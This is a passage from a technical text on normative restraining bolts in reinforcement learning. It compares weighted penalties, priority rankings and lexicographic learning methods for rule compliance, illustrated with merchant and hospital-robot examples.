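Separate violation specifications avoid this. In their 2024 experiment, Neufeld and colleagues attached a penalty of 5 to ◇p and a penalty of 120 to ◇(p ∧ k ∧ ¬u), and set up the environment so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market. The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous square, so it unloaded its goods there, as the contrary-to-duty rule required. It then took the road around the second dangerous square, although the dangerous road offered more resources. That last choice depended on resetting the automata. Without a reset, the first violation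 would have broken the primary rule for good, and the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second square.

The conjunction still correctly tests whether the agent can keep all the rules, but because of the absorption, a passed test can miss conflicts that arise after a breach. In the example with the three merchant rules, the test passes because the agent can take the safe road, so it misses the clash between the rules when the agent is among the bandits. Finding that clash requires repeating the test from the states that follow a breach, without the rule already broken.

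## Settling a conflict by reward weights

Separate penalties keep every rule in effect after a breach, but they also weight the rules against each other. When an agent cannot keep all its rules, it breaks whichever ones lose it the least reward overall. An authority may choose a penalty only to make the agent obey, but in a conflict the relative sizes of the penalties determine how many breaches of one rule the agent will accept to avoid a breach of another.

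### Deriving the exchange rate

For a policy π, let T(π) be the expected discounted task reward, and let N₁(π) and N₂(π) be the expected discounted numbers of breaches of two rules. If each breach of rule 1 costs w₁ and each breach of rule 2 costs w₂, the agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

T(π) − w₁N₁(π) − w₂N₂(π).

Suppose policy A breaks rule 1 in order to keep rule 2, and policy B does the opposite. Comparing the two totals shows that the agent prefers A exactly when

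w₁ · [N₁(A) − N₁(B)] < w₂ · [N₂(B) − N₂(A)] + [T(A) − T(B)].

The left side is the penalty for the extra breaches of rule 1. The right side is the penalty the agent avoids under rule 2, plus any task reward it gains by choosing A.

When the lift is out of order, the hospital robot can either cross the forbidden corridor or deliver late. The fire-safety office has set a penalty of 60 for each step in the corridor, and the pharmacy has set one of 100 for each late delivery. (All the hospital figures here are made up.) With discounting set aside for now, if the corridor takes one step to cross and the task reward is the same either way, the robot uses the corridor, because 60 is less than 100. One late delivery carries the same penalty as 100/60, or about 1.67, steps in the corridor.

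Now suppose the builder halves the length of a time step so that the robot can react faster. Crossing the corridor now takes two steps and incurs a total penalty of 120, while a late delivery is still penalized only once. The robot therefore stays out of the corridor and delivers late, although the rules and penalties are the same.

One can also work backwards from a reward function to the trade-offs it implies. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars. They calculated how many kilometres a car would have to drive per collision for the reward function to score driving and not driving equally. Even the most cautious reward function they examined would score driving at least as high as not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers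 in the United States. Probably none of the researchers who designed these functions wanted this, but the trade-off is hard to see in a list of separate rewards and penalties.

### Late breaches and repeated breaches

Discounting makes a breach cheaper the later it happens. Suppose the robot would enter the corridor at step 5, whereas the pharmacy's deadline passes at step 20. If the corridor again takes one step and the task reward is the same either way, the robot uses the corridor when

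w₁γ⁵ < w₂γ²⁰, or w₂/w₁ > 1/γ¹⁵.

The pharmacy's penalty therefore has to exceed the fire-safety penalty by a factor that depends only on the discount factor and the 15-step gap:

| Discount factor γ | Factor needed | What the robot does with penalties of 60 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.86 | Delivers late |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | Uses the corridor |
| 0.999 | 1.02 | Uses the corridor |

The agent's choice switches at a discount factor γ of about 0.967. A builder who lowers γ to make learning easier may not realise that this also decides a dispute between the pharmacy and the fire-safety office.

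The task reward can also determine which rule the robot obeys. Suppose γ is still 0.9 and the robot earns 100 for the delivery, which it completes at step 12 through the corridor or at step 25 by the permitted route. After discounting, the penalty is 35.4 for using the corridor and 12.2 for lateness. Arriving earlier raises the discounted delivery reward by 21.1. Since 35.4 is more than 12.2 + 21.1, the robot obeys the fire-safety rule. If the builder raises the delivery reward to 120, the gain from arriving earlier grows to 25.3, and the robot uses the corridor. The robot's choice changes at a delivery reward of about 110.

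A weighted sum also lets many small breaches outweigh one large one. Suppose an agent must choose between one large breach now, with a penalty of 120, and a small breach at every step from now on, with a penalty of 5 each. Without discounting, the total penalty for the small breaches exceeds 120 after 25 steps. With γ = 0.99, this takes 28 steps. With γ = 0.9, their total penalty never exceeds 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the agent would commit small breaches forever rather than commit the large one once.

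Whether small breaches should add up depends on the rules. A hospital may well want many noisy nights to count for more than one late meal, but it may not want any number of late meals to justify leaving a patient without oxygen. A weight can't express the second preference in general, because enough undiscounted small breaches will add up to more than any finite penalty.

### When rewarding compliance defeats itself

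The weights discussed so far have been penalties. The original bolt instead rewards compliance, and those rewards are harder to set. In the earlier example of the miniature merchant map, with γ = 0.9, no reward r makes the merchant both leave the wood alone and sell its ore. Neufeld and colleagues derive this for a merchant that earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for selling one, and that can fight or extract and still move in the same step.

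They compare three policies for a merchant that starts in the dangerous square:

- Obey the rule: the merchant fights its way out, extracts only ore and sells it. V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- Ignore the rule: the merchant fights its way out, extracts both ore and wood and sells them. V₂ = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- Stay put: the merchant tries to escape 15 times, fails every time, and receives a penalty of 50 when its damage reaches the maximum. V₃ = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

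For obedience to beat ignoring the rule, V₁ must exceed V₂. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, or

r > 50 + 100γ⁶.

For obedience to beat staying put, V₁ must exceed V₃. The merchant that stays put collects r for five more steps, so r must not be too large:

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)).

With γ = 0.9, these are the incompatible bounds of 103.14 and 59.99. Putting numbers into the three formulas shows what the merchant would do instead:

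| Reward r | Obey | Ignore the rule | Stay put | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | 435.9 | 386.8 | Ignore the rule |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | 625.0 | Stay put |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | 863.2 | Stay put |

When r rises past about 73.6, the merchant switches from ignoring the rule to staying put. If an authority saw the merchant taking wood and raised the reward in response, the merchant would end up selling nothing.

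A lower discount factor would help. With γ = 0.8, any r between 76.2 and 123.3 satisfies both inequalities, and some r satisfies them whenever γ is below about 0.84. But at γ = 0.8, a sale ten steps away is worth only 11% of its nominal reward, compared with 35% at γ = 0.9. Neufeld and colleagues also point out that the builder may already have tuned the discount factor so that the agent can learn its main task.

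The formula for V₂ is questionable because it removes r only when the merchant extracts the wood. Under the 2019 definition, the automaton for "never extract wood" would stay in its "broken" state, so the merchant would lose r at all six remaining steps of the trip. Obeying the rule would then earn more than ignoring it whenever r was above 22.0, and any value between 22.0 and 59.99 would work. The problem would remain for larger rewards, and no value of r would work if the merchant could hold out in the dangerous square for a little over 50 steps instead of 15. Neufeld and colleagues also observed the behaviour in training, where their agents got stuck in cycles that prolonged the run and collected more reward.

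As with the alcohol rule at the cocktail party, this happens because the bolt also rewards the agent at every step when nothing has triggered the rule.

### Penalising breaches instead

A normative restraining bolt attaches a penalty to each violation specification, so an agent that has broken no rule receives no reward or penalty from it. The approach follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 to define an obligation by the sanction for failing to meet it.

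On the miniature map, obeying is now worth 75.4 and staying put is worth −10.3, whatever the size of the penalty. Ignoring the rule is worth 77.4 with a penalty of 100, so the merchant still takes the wood, and 74.8 with a penalty of 104, so the merchant leaves it. The penalty no longer has an upper limit, at least while this is the only rule, so the authority can safely choose a much larger one.

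Neufeld and colleagues write violation specifications for three types of obligation. Here β is the condition that triggers the obligation, α is what the agent must do or bring about, and δ is a deadline:

| Type | What the agent must do | Violation specification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Make α true whenever β is true | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | Unload the goods when bandits attack |
| Maintenance | Keep α true from β until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Keep the medicine box locked from pickup until a nurse takes it |
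| Achievement | Make α true at least once after β and before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After leaving home, reach the market before sunset |

Each specification is the negation of the formula for compliance. For a punctual obligation, the compliance formula is □(β → α), and its negation is true if at some point β is true and α is false. The specification for a maintenance obligation becomes true if α fails before the deadline, and the one for an achievement obligation becomes true if the deadline arrives before α is achieved. In an experiment with the market rule and a penalty of 50, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived before sunset.

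The achievement formula becomes true only if the deadline occurs during the run. If an episode can end before sunset, a merchant that never reaches the market may therefore avoid the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. Penalties remove the agent's incentive to prolong a run, but they can give it an incentive to end the run early.

### Counting more than one breach

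A violation specification begins with "eventually", so it stays true once it becomes true. With an ordinary automaton, the agent would receive the penalty at every step after the first breach, whatever it did.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its starting state, where it can register a new breach. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the obligation is still in force. If the robot unlocks the medicine box halfway to the ward, it must still relock the box and keep it locked for the rest of the way. Returning to the starting state would erase the record that the robot had picked up the medicine.

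The 2024 version added these resets as a separate mechanism. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues wrote them into the transition function of the extended MDP, which defines the resulting learning problem precisely.

A breach of a punctual prohibition counts once for every step it lasts, so a merchant that spends three steps in a dangerous square receives three penalties. This gives the merchant a reason to leave quickly, but it also makes the exchange rate depend on the length of a time step, as in the hospital corridor.

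### Permissions as cancelling rewards

To permit an exception to a rule, the 2024 bolt adds a reward that exactly cancels the penalty for the prohibited act. In one experiment, Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 100 for extracting wood and a reward of 100 for extracting wood while carrying none. The merchant's first extraction triggered both, for a net bolt reward of 0. A second extraction would have triggered only the penalty. The trained merchant extracted wood once and then left the other trees alone.

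This works only if the reward equals the penalty. If the penalty were 100 and the reward 130, the merchant would have an incentive of 30 to use the exception. If the reward were 70, the merchant would lose 30 for doing something it is allowed to do. Anyone who raises the penalty for the prohibition has to raise the reward for its exceptions by the same amount. That is easy for a single designer, but the amounts could differ if one authority set the prohibition and another granted the exception. The published experiments do not test this case.

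### The pacifist merchant

The contrary-to-duty experiment described earlier is also the clearest test of hand-chosen weights. Neufeld and colleagues call the experiment's two rules "pacifist". The merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous square and a penalty of 120 for failing to unload its goods during an attack there. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded in the first dangerous square and took the safe road around the second.

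The penalty of 5 did not affect what the merchant did in the first square, which it could not avoid. There it could either unload, losing its goods and incurring the task's own penalty for unloading outside the market, or fight, which reduced its reward by 120.

The penalty of 5 looks very small compared with the rewards for goods, and it probably wasn't enough by itself to keep the merchant out of the second square. Entering would also have led to another attack, forcing the merchant to give up its goods again or take a penalty of 120 for fighting. In effect, the second rule adds to what the merchant loses by breaking the first.

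Later calculations support this reading. Using an algorithm that computes weights from a ranking of the rules, Neufeld and colleagues found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough for the same two rules, so the hand-chosen values were a little under twice as large as necessary. The rule against dangerous squares, which needed only 2.9 here, needed 57.5 when they combined it with the rule about reaching the market by sunset. The two experiments also differed in whether the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, so the companion rule may not explain the whole difference. The weight a rule needs depends on the map, the task and the other rules in the bolt, so neither 2.9 nor 57.5 measures how important the rule against dangerous squares is.

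### Choosing the weights in practice

Reward weights have two advantages. The agent can learn from the combined reward with ordinary Q-learning, so it needs no model of its environment. The learning problem also has an optimal policy for any finite weights, even when two rules contradict each other, whereas a method that requires every rule to be satisfied would find no policy.

The penalty for the broken rule can also give the agent a reason to avoid conflicts. An earlier paper by Neufeld, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), used a logic in which one norm can override another, and to encourage this avoidance it suggested a smaller penalty for violating the overridden norm. A weighted sum provides such a penalty automatically. The hospital robot loses 60 or 100 whenever it has to choose between the corridor and a late delivery, so it has a reason to leave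 earlier if that avoids the choice.

The main practical difficulty is deciding how large the penalties should be. De Giacomo and colleagues ask only for the order of magnitude of the task rewards. That may be enough to set a single penalty that has to outweigh the task, since the authority can choose one far larger than necessary. It is not enough when rules conflict, because penalties of 60 and 100 can produce the opposite behaviour to penalties of 100 and 60, even though their order of magnitude is the same.

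Neufeld and colleagues chose their 2024 weights by trial and error, and they say the weights for the original restraining bolt were chosen the same way. Tulcan (2026) still names this as a limitation of the normative version in *Built to Behave*, a thesis that compares several kinds of restraining bolt. For each attempt, the builder must train an agent, inspect its behaviour and adjust the numbers. Small adjustments often have no visible effect until one crosses a threshold. On the miniature map, a penalty of 100 leaves the merchant's behaviour unchanged, while a penalty of 104 makes it obey. An automated search by sampling can do some of this work, but somebody still has to specify which behaviour counts as good.

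Knox and colleagues list trial-and-error reward design as a warning sign, because tuning rewards to improve an agent's performance can have consequences that nobody has examined. When a bolt has several rules, a builder who tunes the weights this way sees only the conflicts that come up during testing. Weights that give the right result when the lift fails may give the wrong one when two patients need medicine at once. Knox and colleagues also advise researchers to report the discount factor and the duration of a time step along with the reward function. In the hospital example, either one can change which rule the robot breaks when rules conflict.

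Setting a penalty higher than necessary is a poor solution once there is more than one rule. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained agents to play Pac-Man with one norm against eating ghosts and another that required eating one early in the game. When they set the penalty for eating ghosts too high, the agents broke the other norm more often. If separate authorities set the penalties, each could respond to breaches of its own rule by raising its own penalty.

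Weights that work for one agent may also fail for another. De Giacomo and colleagues did not face this problem when they moved a bolt between agents, because both agents could satisfy the whole specification. If the rules conflict, an agent that is slower, or that earns more for its task, can break a different rule under the same bolt. This is an inference from the inequality above, and it weakens one attraction of restraining bolts, which is that people can write them without knowing much about the agent.

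Finally, a weighted sum is bad at sharing out breaches fairly. Suppose the hospital wants the compromise described earlier, in which the robot uses the corridor on half of the days when the lift fails and delivers late on the other half. If the penalties don't change from day to day, the robot will choose the breach with the smaller penalty every time, so it will either always use the corridor or always deliver late. If the two penalties were exactly equal, the robot could alternate without losing reward, but nothing in the reward would make it do so. The builder could add a rule that limits how often the robot may use each option, but that rule would need a weight too.

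## Strict priority orders

A hospital may be sure that fire safety comes before punctual deliveries without being able to put a number on either. It can then give the robot's builder a ranking instead of weights. The usual formal version is a lexicographic order. The highest-ranked rule settles every comparison between two policies unless they do equally well on it, and only then does the second rule count, and so on down the list. (Dictionaries order words the same way: the second letter matters only if the first letters match.)

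Under a strict priority order, a policy with no expected breaches of the first rule and 40 of the second beats a policy with 0.001 expected breaches of the first and none of the second. Designers don't have to decide how many breaches of the second rule are as bad as one breach of the first. But training is difficult, because ordinary Q-learning works with a single reward rather than a ranking of rules.

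In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues added rankings to restraining bolts. Their ordered normative restraining bolt contains violation specifications and a total order over them, but no penalties. An algorithm calculates the penalties before training starts.

### One objective for each rule

With a normative bolt, the agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus the penalties for any breaches. Neufeld and colleagues rewrite this as the product of two lists:

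R⃗ = [−B₁, …, −B_N, R] and w⃗ = [r₁, …, r_N, 1]

Here Bᵢ is 1 if the agent breaches rule i at this step and 0 otherwise, rᵢ is the penalty for rule i, and R is the task reward. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives R − Σ rᵢBᵢ, the same reward as before.

The only change is that the agent now learns a separate Q-function for each rule and another for the task. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum of these Q-values. A builder can therefore compare two policies rule by rule, and can change a weight without discarding what the agent has learned.

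### The prioritized compliance policy

The target is what Neufeld and colleagues call a prioritized compliance policy. Such a policy has, from every state, the fewest expected discounted breaches of the first rule. Among the policies that meet this condition, it also does best on the second rule, and so on down the list. The definition doesn't include the task reward, so a builder would naturally choose, from the policies that qualify, the one with the highest task reward.

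Unlike a maximally compliant policy, a prioritized compliance policy always exists. The published proof uses induction on the number of rules. With one rule, the policy is the optimal one for that rule. If the claim holds for N rules, it also holds when another is added at the bottom of the ranking, because we can choose the best policy for the new rule from those left after applying the first N rules in order of priority.

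The proof omits the reason that a single surviving policy is best from every state, but this follows from a standard fact about finite MDPs with γ below 1. A policy is optimal for a rule from every state exactly when it takes only actions with the highest Q-value for that rule. The first round is therefore equivalent to deleting all other actions. This leaves a smaller MDP with at least one action in every state, and that MDP has a policy that is optimal for the second rule from every state.

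In the three-inspector example, suppose "A before B" ranks first, "B before C" second and "C before A" last. At the junction, the first rule eliminates going to B first, which leaves A and C, and the second eliminates C. The agent goes to A and breaks the lowest-ranked rule. The ranking picks an action even though none is optimal for all three rules. If every state has an action that is optimal for all the rules, the ranking makes no difference, because a maximally compliant policy is never eliminated.

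The definition is very strict, and discounting makes it stricter. Suppose the agent cannot avoid breaking the top rule once. With γ = 0.99, delaying that breach by one step lowers its discounted count from 1 to 0.99. This is an improvement on the top rule, so the agent has to delay, however many breaches of lower rules that causes. Neufeld and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definition.

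### The convex hull

To train the agent on a single reward, the builder needs penalties that lead to the same policy as the ranking. Suppose the hospital robot has four possible policies that earn the same task reward but differ in how often the robot uses the forbidden corridor and how often it delivers late. The numbers are made up.

```
Late deliveries
  6 |  A
  5 |
  4 |
  3 |      B
  2 |              C
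  1 |
  0 |                  D
    +----------------------
       0   1   2   3   4    Corridor breaches
```

Let w₁ be the penalty for a corridor breach and w₂ the penalty for a late delivery. The total penalty is then 6w₂ for policy A, w₁ + 3w₂ for B, 3w₁ + 2w₂ for C and 4w₁ for D. The robot chooses D if w₁ is less than w₂, B if w₁ is between w₂ and 3w₂, and A if w₁ is more than 3w₂.

It never chooses C, because C beats B only when w₂ is more than twice w₁, and beats D only when w₁ is more than twice w₂. On the plot, C lies above the straight line from B to D.

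The convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights, here A, B and D. Under a strict ranking, the best policy is always at one end of the hull. If fire safety comes first, that policy is A, which is also best whenever w₁ is above 3w₂. If the pharmacy comes first, it is D.

Although no finite weight can express a strict preference in general, a large enough one can in a single fixed environment with finitely many states and discounting. There, the agent can trade only a limited number of breaches of one rule for a breach of another, and a large enough weight exceeds that limit. In the example, a ratio slightly above three is enough, but it would not be if the hospital opened a new wing where one trip through the corridor prevented ten late deliveries.

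### From the hull to the penalties

A real agent has too many policies to plot, so Neufeld and colleagues find the hull with convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, an estimate of the best achievable value, and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for the next states. Convex hull value iteration instead stores a set of lists for each state. Each list gives the expected breaches of each rule and the expected task reward under one policy that could still turn out to be best.

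To update a state, the algorithm scales the sets for the possible next states by the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and adds them together. It then adds the breaches and reward of the current step, and merges the results for all actions. Finally, it discards the lists that are not best under any choice of weights.

The builder then picks the list that the ranking favours, belonging to policy π\*, and solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums:

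- minimise r₁ + … + r_N
- subject to w⃗ · V⃗^π\*(s) ≥ w⃗ · V⃗^π(s) + ε for every other policy π on the hull and every state s
- with every rᵢ above 0.

V⃗^π(s) is the list of values for policy π from state s, and ε is a small positive margin. The constraints require the chosen policy to beat every rival policy once the penalties are applied. In practice, the builder needs the constraints only for states where an episode can start. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the resulting weights is a prioritized compliance policy.

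The program minimises the sum of the penalties, not each penalty separately. The weights also leave only the margin ε between the right policy and its nearest rival. The theorem covers agents that have found an optimal policy, but an agent whose Q-values are slightly wrong could easily end up with the rival.

### Why the higher-ranked rule got the smaller penalty

In the main experiment, the merchant's first priority is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to stay out of dangerous squares. The algorithm returned a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for each dangerous square. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous square, which was unavoidable, and went around the second.

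The behaviour follows the ranking, but the penalties seem to be the wrong way round. Neufeld and colleagues do not comment on this. A plausible interpretation is that the task reward already encourages the merchant to obey the higher-ranked rule. The merchant earns something by going to the market, so the market penalty only has to make up the difference between those earnings and the penalty for danger. The task reward does not encourage obeying the danger rule, so that rule's penalty has to outweigh the extra goods on the dangerous road.

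A simplified version with three policies and no discounting shows the effect. Its rewards are made up to give penalties close to the published ones. With a margin of ε = 1, the linear program requires a danger penalty of at least 95 − 40 + 1 = 56 and a market penalty of at least 56 − 40 + 1 = 17.

| Policy | Task reward | Missed deadlines | Dangerous squares | Total with penalties of 17 and 56 | Total if task rewards halve | Total if task rewards double |
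|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 | −17 | −17 | −17 |
| Take the safer road | 40 | 0 | 1 | −16 | −36 | 24 |
| Take the richer road | 95 | 0 | 2 | −17 | −64.5 | 78 |

With the original rewards, the safer road scores highest, by 1 point. If market prices halve and the penalties stay the same, the merchant stays near home and breaks the top-ranked rule. If prices double, it takes the richer road and enters a dangerous square it could have avoided. The ranking is the same in all three cases, but the penalties enforce it only for the rewards used to calculate them.

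On this reading, anyone who changes the merchant's task reward has to recompute the penalties, even if no rule has changed. The builder could also leave a wider margin. In the simplified version, penalties of 201 for the market rule and 200 for the danger rule give the right behaviour at all three price levels.

When the danger rule was the merchant's only rule, it circled near home, which suggests that the sale alone did not make up for the danger penalty. This fits the interpretation, but the interpretation is untested, and the real calculation also involves discounting and many more policies. Neufeld and colleagues have published their code, so one could test the interpretation by adding a fixed bonus for reaching the market by either road. If the interpretation is right, the market penalty should fall and the danger penalty should barely change. In the simplified version, a bonus of 10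 lowers the market penalty from 17 to 7 and leaves the danger penalty at 56.

### What the calculation costs

Computing the two penalties took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the map is small and there were only two rules. The other experiments ran on a machine with 16 GB.

The hull makes the calculation slow. In the worst case, it contains a point for every policy, and there are |Act|^|S| policies, where |Act| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For four actions and the 105 states of a 35-square board with one three-state automaton, that is 4¹⁰⁵, or about 10⁶³. Real hulls are much smaller, because most of these policies are not best for any weights and the program can skip states that the agent cannot reach. But each new rule multiplies the number of states, which is the exponent in the worst-case count.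 The usual algorithm for the linear program can also take exponential time in the worst case, although it is normally fast.

Computing the penalties also requires a model of the environment, a drawback that Neufeld and colleagues say little about. They present their method as one for agents without such a model, and the merchant does learn without one, but value iteration uses the transition probabilities. With that model and the finished hull, the builder could read off the desired policy directly and skip the training. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding out which penalties a ranking implies than for building a large system. The researchers themselves call the method very demanding and say that other ways of solving the multi-objective problem deserve study.

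### Suspending and restoring a rule

Because each rule has its own Q-function, the builder can switch a rule off without retraining the agent. At step t, the agent chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ · f(φᵢ, t) · Qᵢ(s, a),

where Q is the Q-function for the task, Qᵢ is the negative of the expected discounted breaches of rule i, and f(φᵢ, t) is 1 while rule i is in force and 0 while it is suspended.

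Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the rule against extracting wood, for which they computed a penalty of 88.1. A permission to extract wood while carrying none added a reward of 88.1 to cancel the penalty, but it took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree without extracting wood, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and left the rest alone.

Suspending a rule may make the other penalties wrong, because the linear program computed them as a set. If the authority suspended the unloading rule in the "pacifist" experiment, for example, the penalty of 2.9 would probably be too small to keep the merchant out of dangerous squares. The builder then has to solve the linear program again with the suspended rule's penalty fixed at 0. The hull, which takes the most computation, stays valid. Adding a rule that was not in the bolt when the builder computed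 the hull would require a new hull and new training, because the rule brings its own automaton and its own column of breaches.

Switching a rule off may also work less well than retraining. If the Q-functions describe the trained policy, as the notation suggests, the merchant estimates its future earnings as if it will keep obeying the suspended rule. After the ban on wood ends, it may take wood from the tree in front of it but ignore a detour to a large forest, because its estimates for that route include no wood. It also cannot anticipate the permission that comes at step 15, so it has no reason to wait at the first tree. Both limitations are inferences from the formula, and the wood experiment is too simple to reveal them.

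### Ranking the actions directly

A learner can also apply the ranking each time it chooses an action, without using penalties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give each objective its own Q-function. The agent first keeps the actions whose value for the top objective is within a small tolerance τ of the best. Among those, it keeps the ones within τ of the best for the second objective, and so on down the ranking. It then picks at random from the remaining actions, apart from occasional exploratory moves.

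Suppose the hospital robot can use the corridor, wait for the lift or take a ramp. The corridor breaks the fire-safety rule, so the robot rules it out first. Waiting usually makes the delivery late, so the robot rules that out second and takes the ramp. When the robot updates its estimate of future late deliveries, it considers only actions that passed the fire-safety filter. It therefore bases the estimate on staying out of the corridor in future.

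Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The agent doesn't need a model of the environment. τ must also be smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions. As printed, this condition includes actions with equal values, for which no positive τ would be small enough. The intended gap is presumably the smallest one between actions whose values differ, because lower-ranked objectives affect the choice only where the higher ones tie.

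Nobody knows that gap before training. If τ is too large, the agent treats real differences in the top rule as ties. If τ is too small, random errors in the Q-values break genuine ties, and the lower rules lose their influence. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any τ, the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, or one whole breach if the objective counts breaches. The third objective, which would be the task in a bolt with two rules, has no such bound.

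For problems too large for a table of Q-values, the same paper describes policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy directly. They improve the top objective fastest and each lower one more slowly, without letting the higher ones get noticeably worse. The result is lexicographically optimal to the extent that the underlying learning algorithm finds an optimum, which may be only a local one.

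The experiments compare methods on tasks with one safety cost, ranked first, and one reward. In a large grid world with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction on 10% of steps, the deep-learning version of the filter was the safest method but earned no reward. The two policy-gradient versions were somewhat less safe and earned the most reward. The first result is arguably correct under a strict ranking, because no amount of reward can make up for lower safety.

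In a simulation of a busy road junction, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic methods still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. Someone who had ranked avoiding collisions first might disagree, since the agent kept pursuing its destination without having learned to avoid them.

Learning time also grew more slowly than the number of objectives in the test, which is encouraging for restraining bolts with many rules. However, the test used random environments with a fixed 256 or 512 states. Each new rule in a restraining bolt adds an automaton, so the number of states would grow too.

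Later work has mostly tried to remove the tolerance problem or extend the method. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a variant in which an objective stops mattering once it reaches a set level. They note that the Bellman equation, the step-by-step relation that Q-learning uses, does not apply to such methods, and that some of them fail to reach the goal. They propose adjusting the policy by projection instead. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also adjust the policy by projection in *LPPG-RL*, and object that earlier methods need either hand-tuned thresholds or a finite set of states and actions.

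*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies the filter to planning with known transition probabilities. It includes automaton states, as a restraining bolt does, and its top-ranked cost can be that of the worst single moment in a run instead of the total. That would suit a rule under which one serious breach matters more than many slight ones. The method still has a slack parameter, and the resulting loss can add up over a run. With a slack of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the loss can reach 1.

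Such rankings have also been useful for norms outside restraining bolts. Schiehl (2023) combined lexicographic learning with an external program that reasons about norms. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), one version of the agent minimises violations first, then non-compliance with norms it has defeated, and considers its reward last. A longer ranking adds a goal objective above the reward, so someone must mark the goal states.

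### Ranking probabilities instead of breaches

Neufeld and colleagues rank policies by how many breaches they lead to. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) instead ranks them by how likely they are to satisfy each specification. The specifications are ω-regular objectives, which describe runs that never end and can express demands such as "keep returning to the charging station forever". The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first objective, then the probability of satisfying the second among the policies that achieve this, and so on. The method translates the ranked objectives into a single reward, so standard learning algorithms work without a model of the environment. A journal version, *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), adds weighted objectives.

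A strict ranking can greatly reduce the chance of meeting a lower objective for a smaller gain on a higher one. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid moves two squares with probability p and one square otherwise. Its first objective is to keep visiting one of two pairs of squares, its second is to avoid dangerous squares, and its third is to reach a charging square at some point. For p = 0.5, the robot achieves the three objectives with probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 under the strict ranking. If the second and third objectives share a rank, the probabilities become 1, 0.5 and 1.

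Ranking by probability also gives an agent no reason to limit its breaches when it cannot avoid them all. In a smaller grid, the robot cannot pursue its first objective forever without entering a dangerous field, so every policy that does best on that objective has probability 0 of satisfying "never enter danger". These policies all tie on the second objective, even those that enter dangerous fields the robot could easily go around. Ranking by the number of breaches would still favor going around them. Counting therefore seems the better basis for ranking when an agent will sometimes have to break a rule, though Hahn and colleagues do not make this comparison.

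Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi and colleagues rank a task below a specification of this kind. Their agent follows the policy with the highest average reward among those most likely to satisfy the specification. This is guaranteed only if the agent can get from any state to any other and no finite series of mistakes can make the specification impossible to satisfy. "Keep returning to the charging station" meets the second condition, but "never serve alcohol to minors" does not, because a single violation breaks it permanently.

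Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, build priorities into the specification language. They extend LTLf with a prioritized "and", which joins goals in order of importance, and an ordered "or", which lists acceptable alternatives from best to worst. A hospital could write "deliver by lift or, failing that, by the ramp". Each run gets a score for how far it falls short of these preferences, and the algorithm finds the policy with the lowest expected score. Because it compares averages, the algorithm can presumably choose a policy with a small chance of a bad run if the other runs go better, which a strict ranking of probabilities would forbid.

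| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Neufeld and colleagues | Transition probabilities and task rewards, to compute the penalties | Any optimal policy has the fewest discounted breaches in order of rank |
| Skalse and colleagues, with Q-functions | Finite states and actions, and a small enough tolerance | Convergence to a lexicographically optimal policy |
| Hahn and colleagues | A suitable automaton for each objective, but no model | The highest probability of satisfaction in order of rank |
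| Kazemi and colleagues | An environment and a specification that allow recovery from any mistake, but no model | The highest average reward among the policies most likely to comply |
| Li and colleagues | Transition probabilities | The lowest expected dissatisfaction score |

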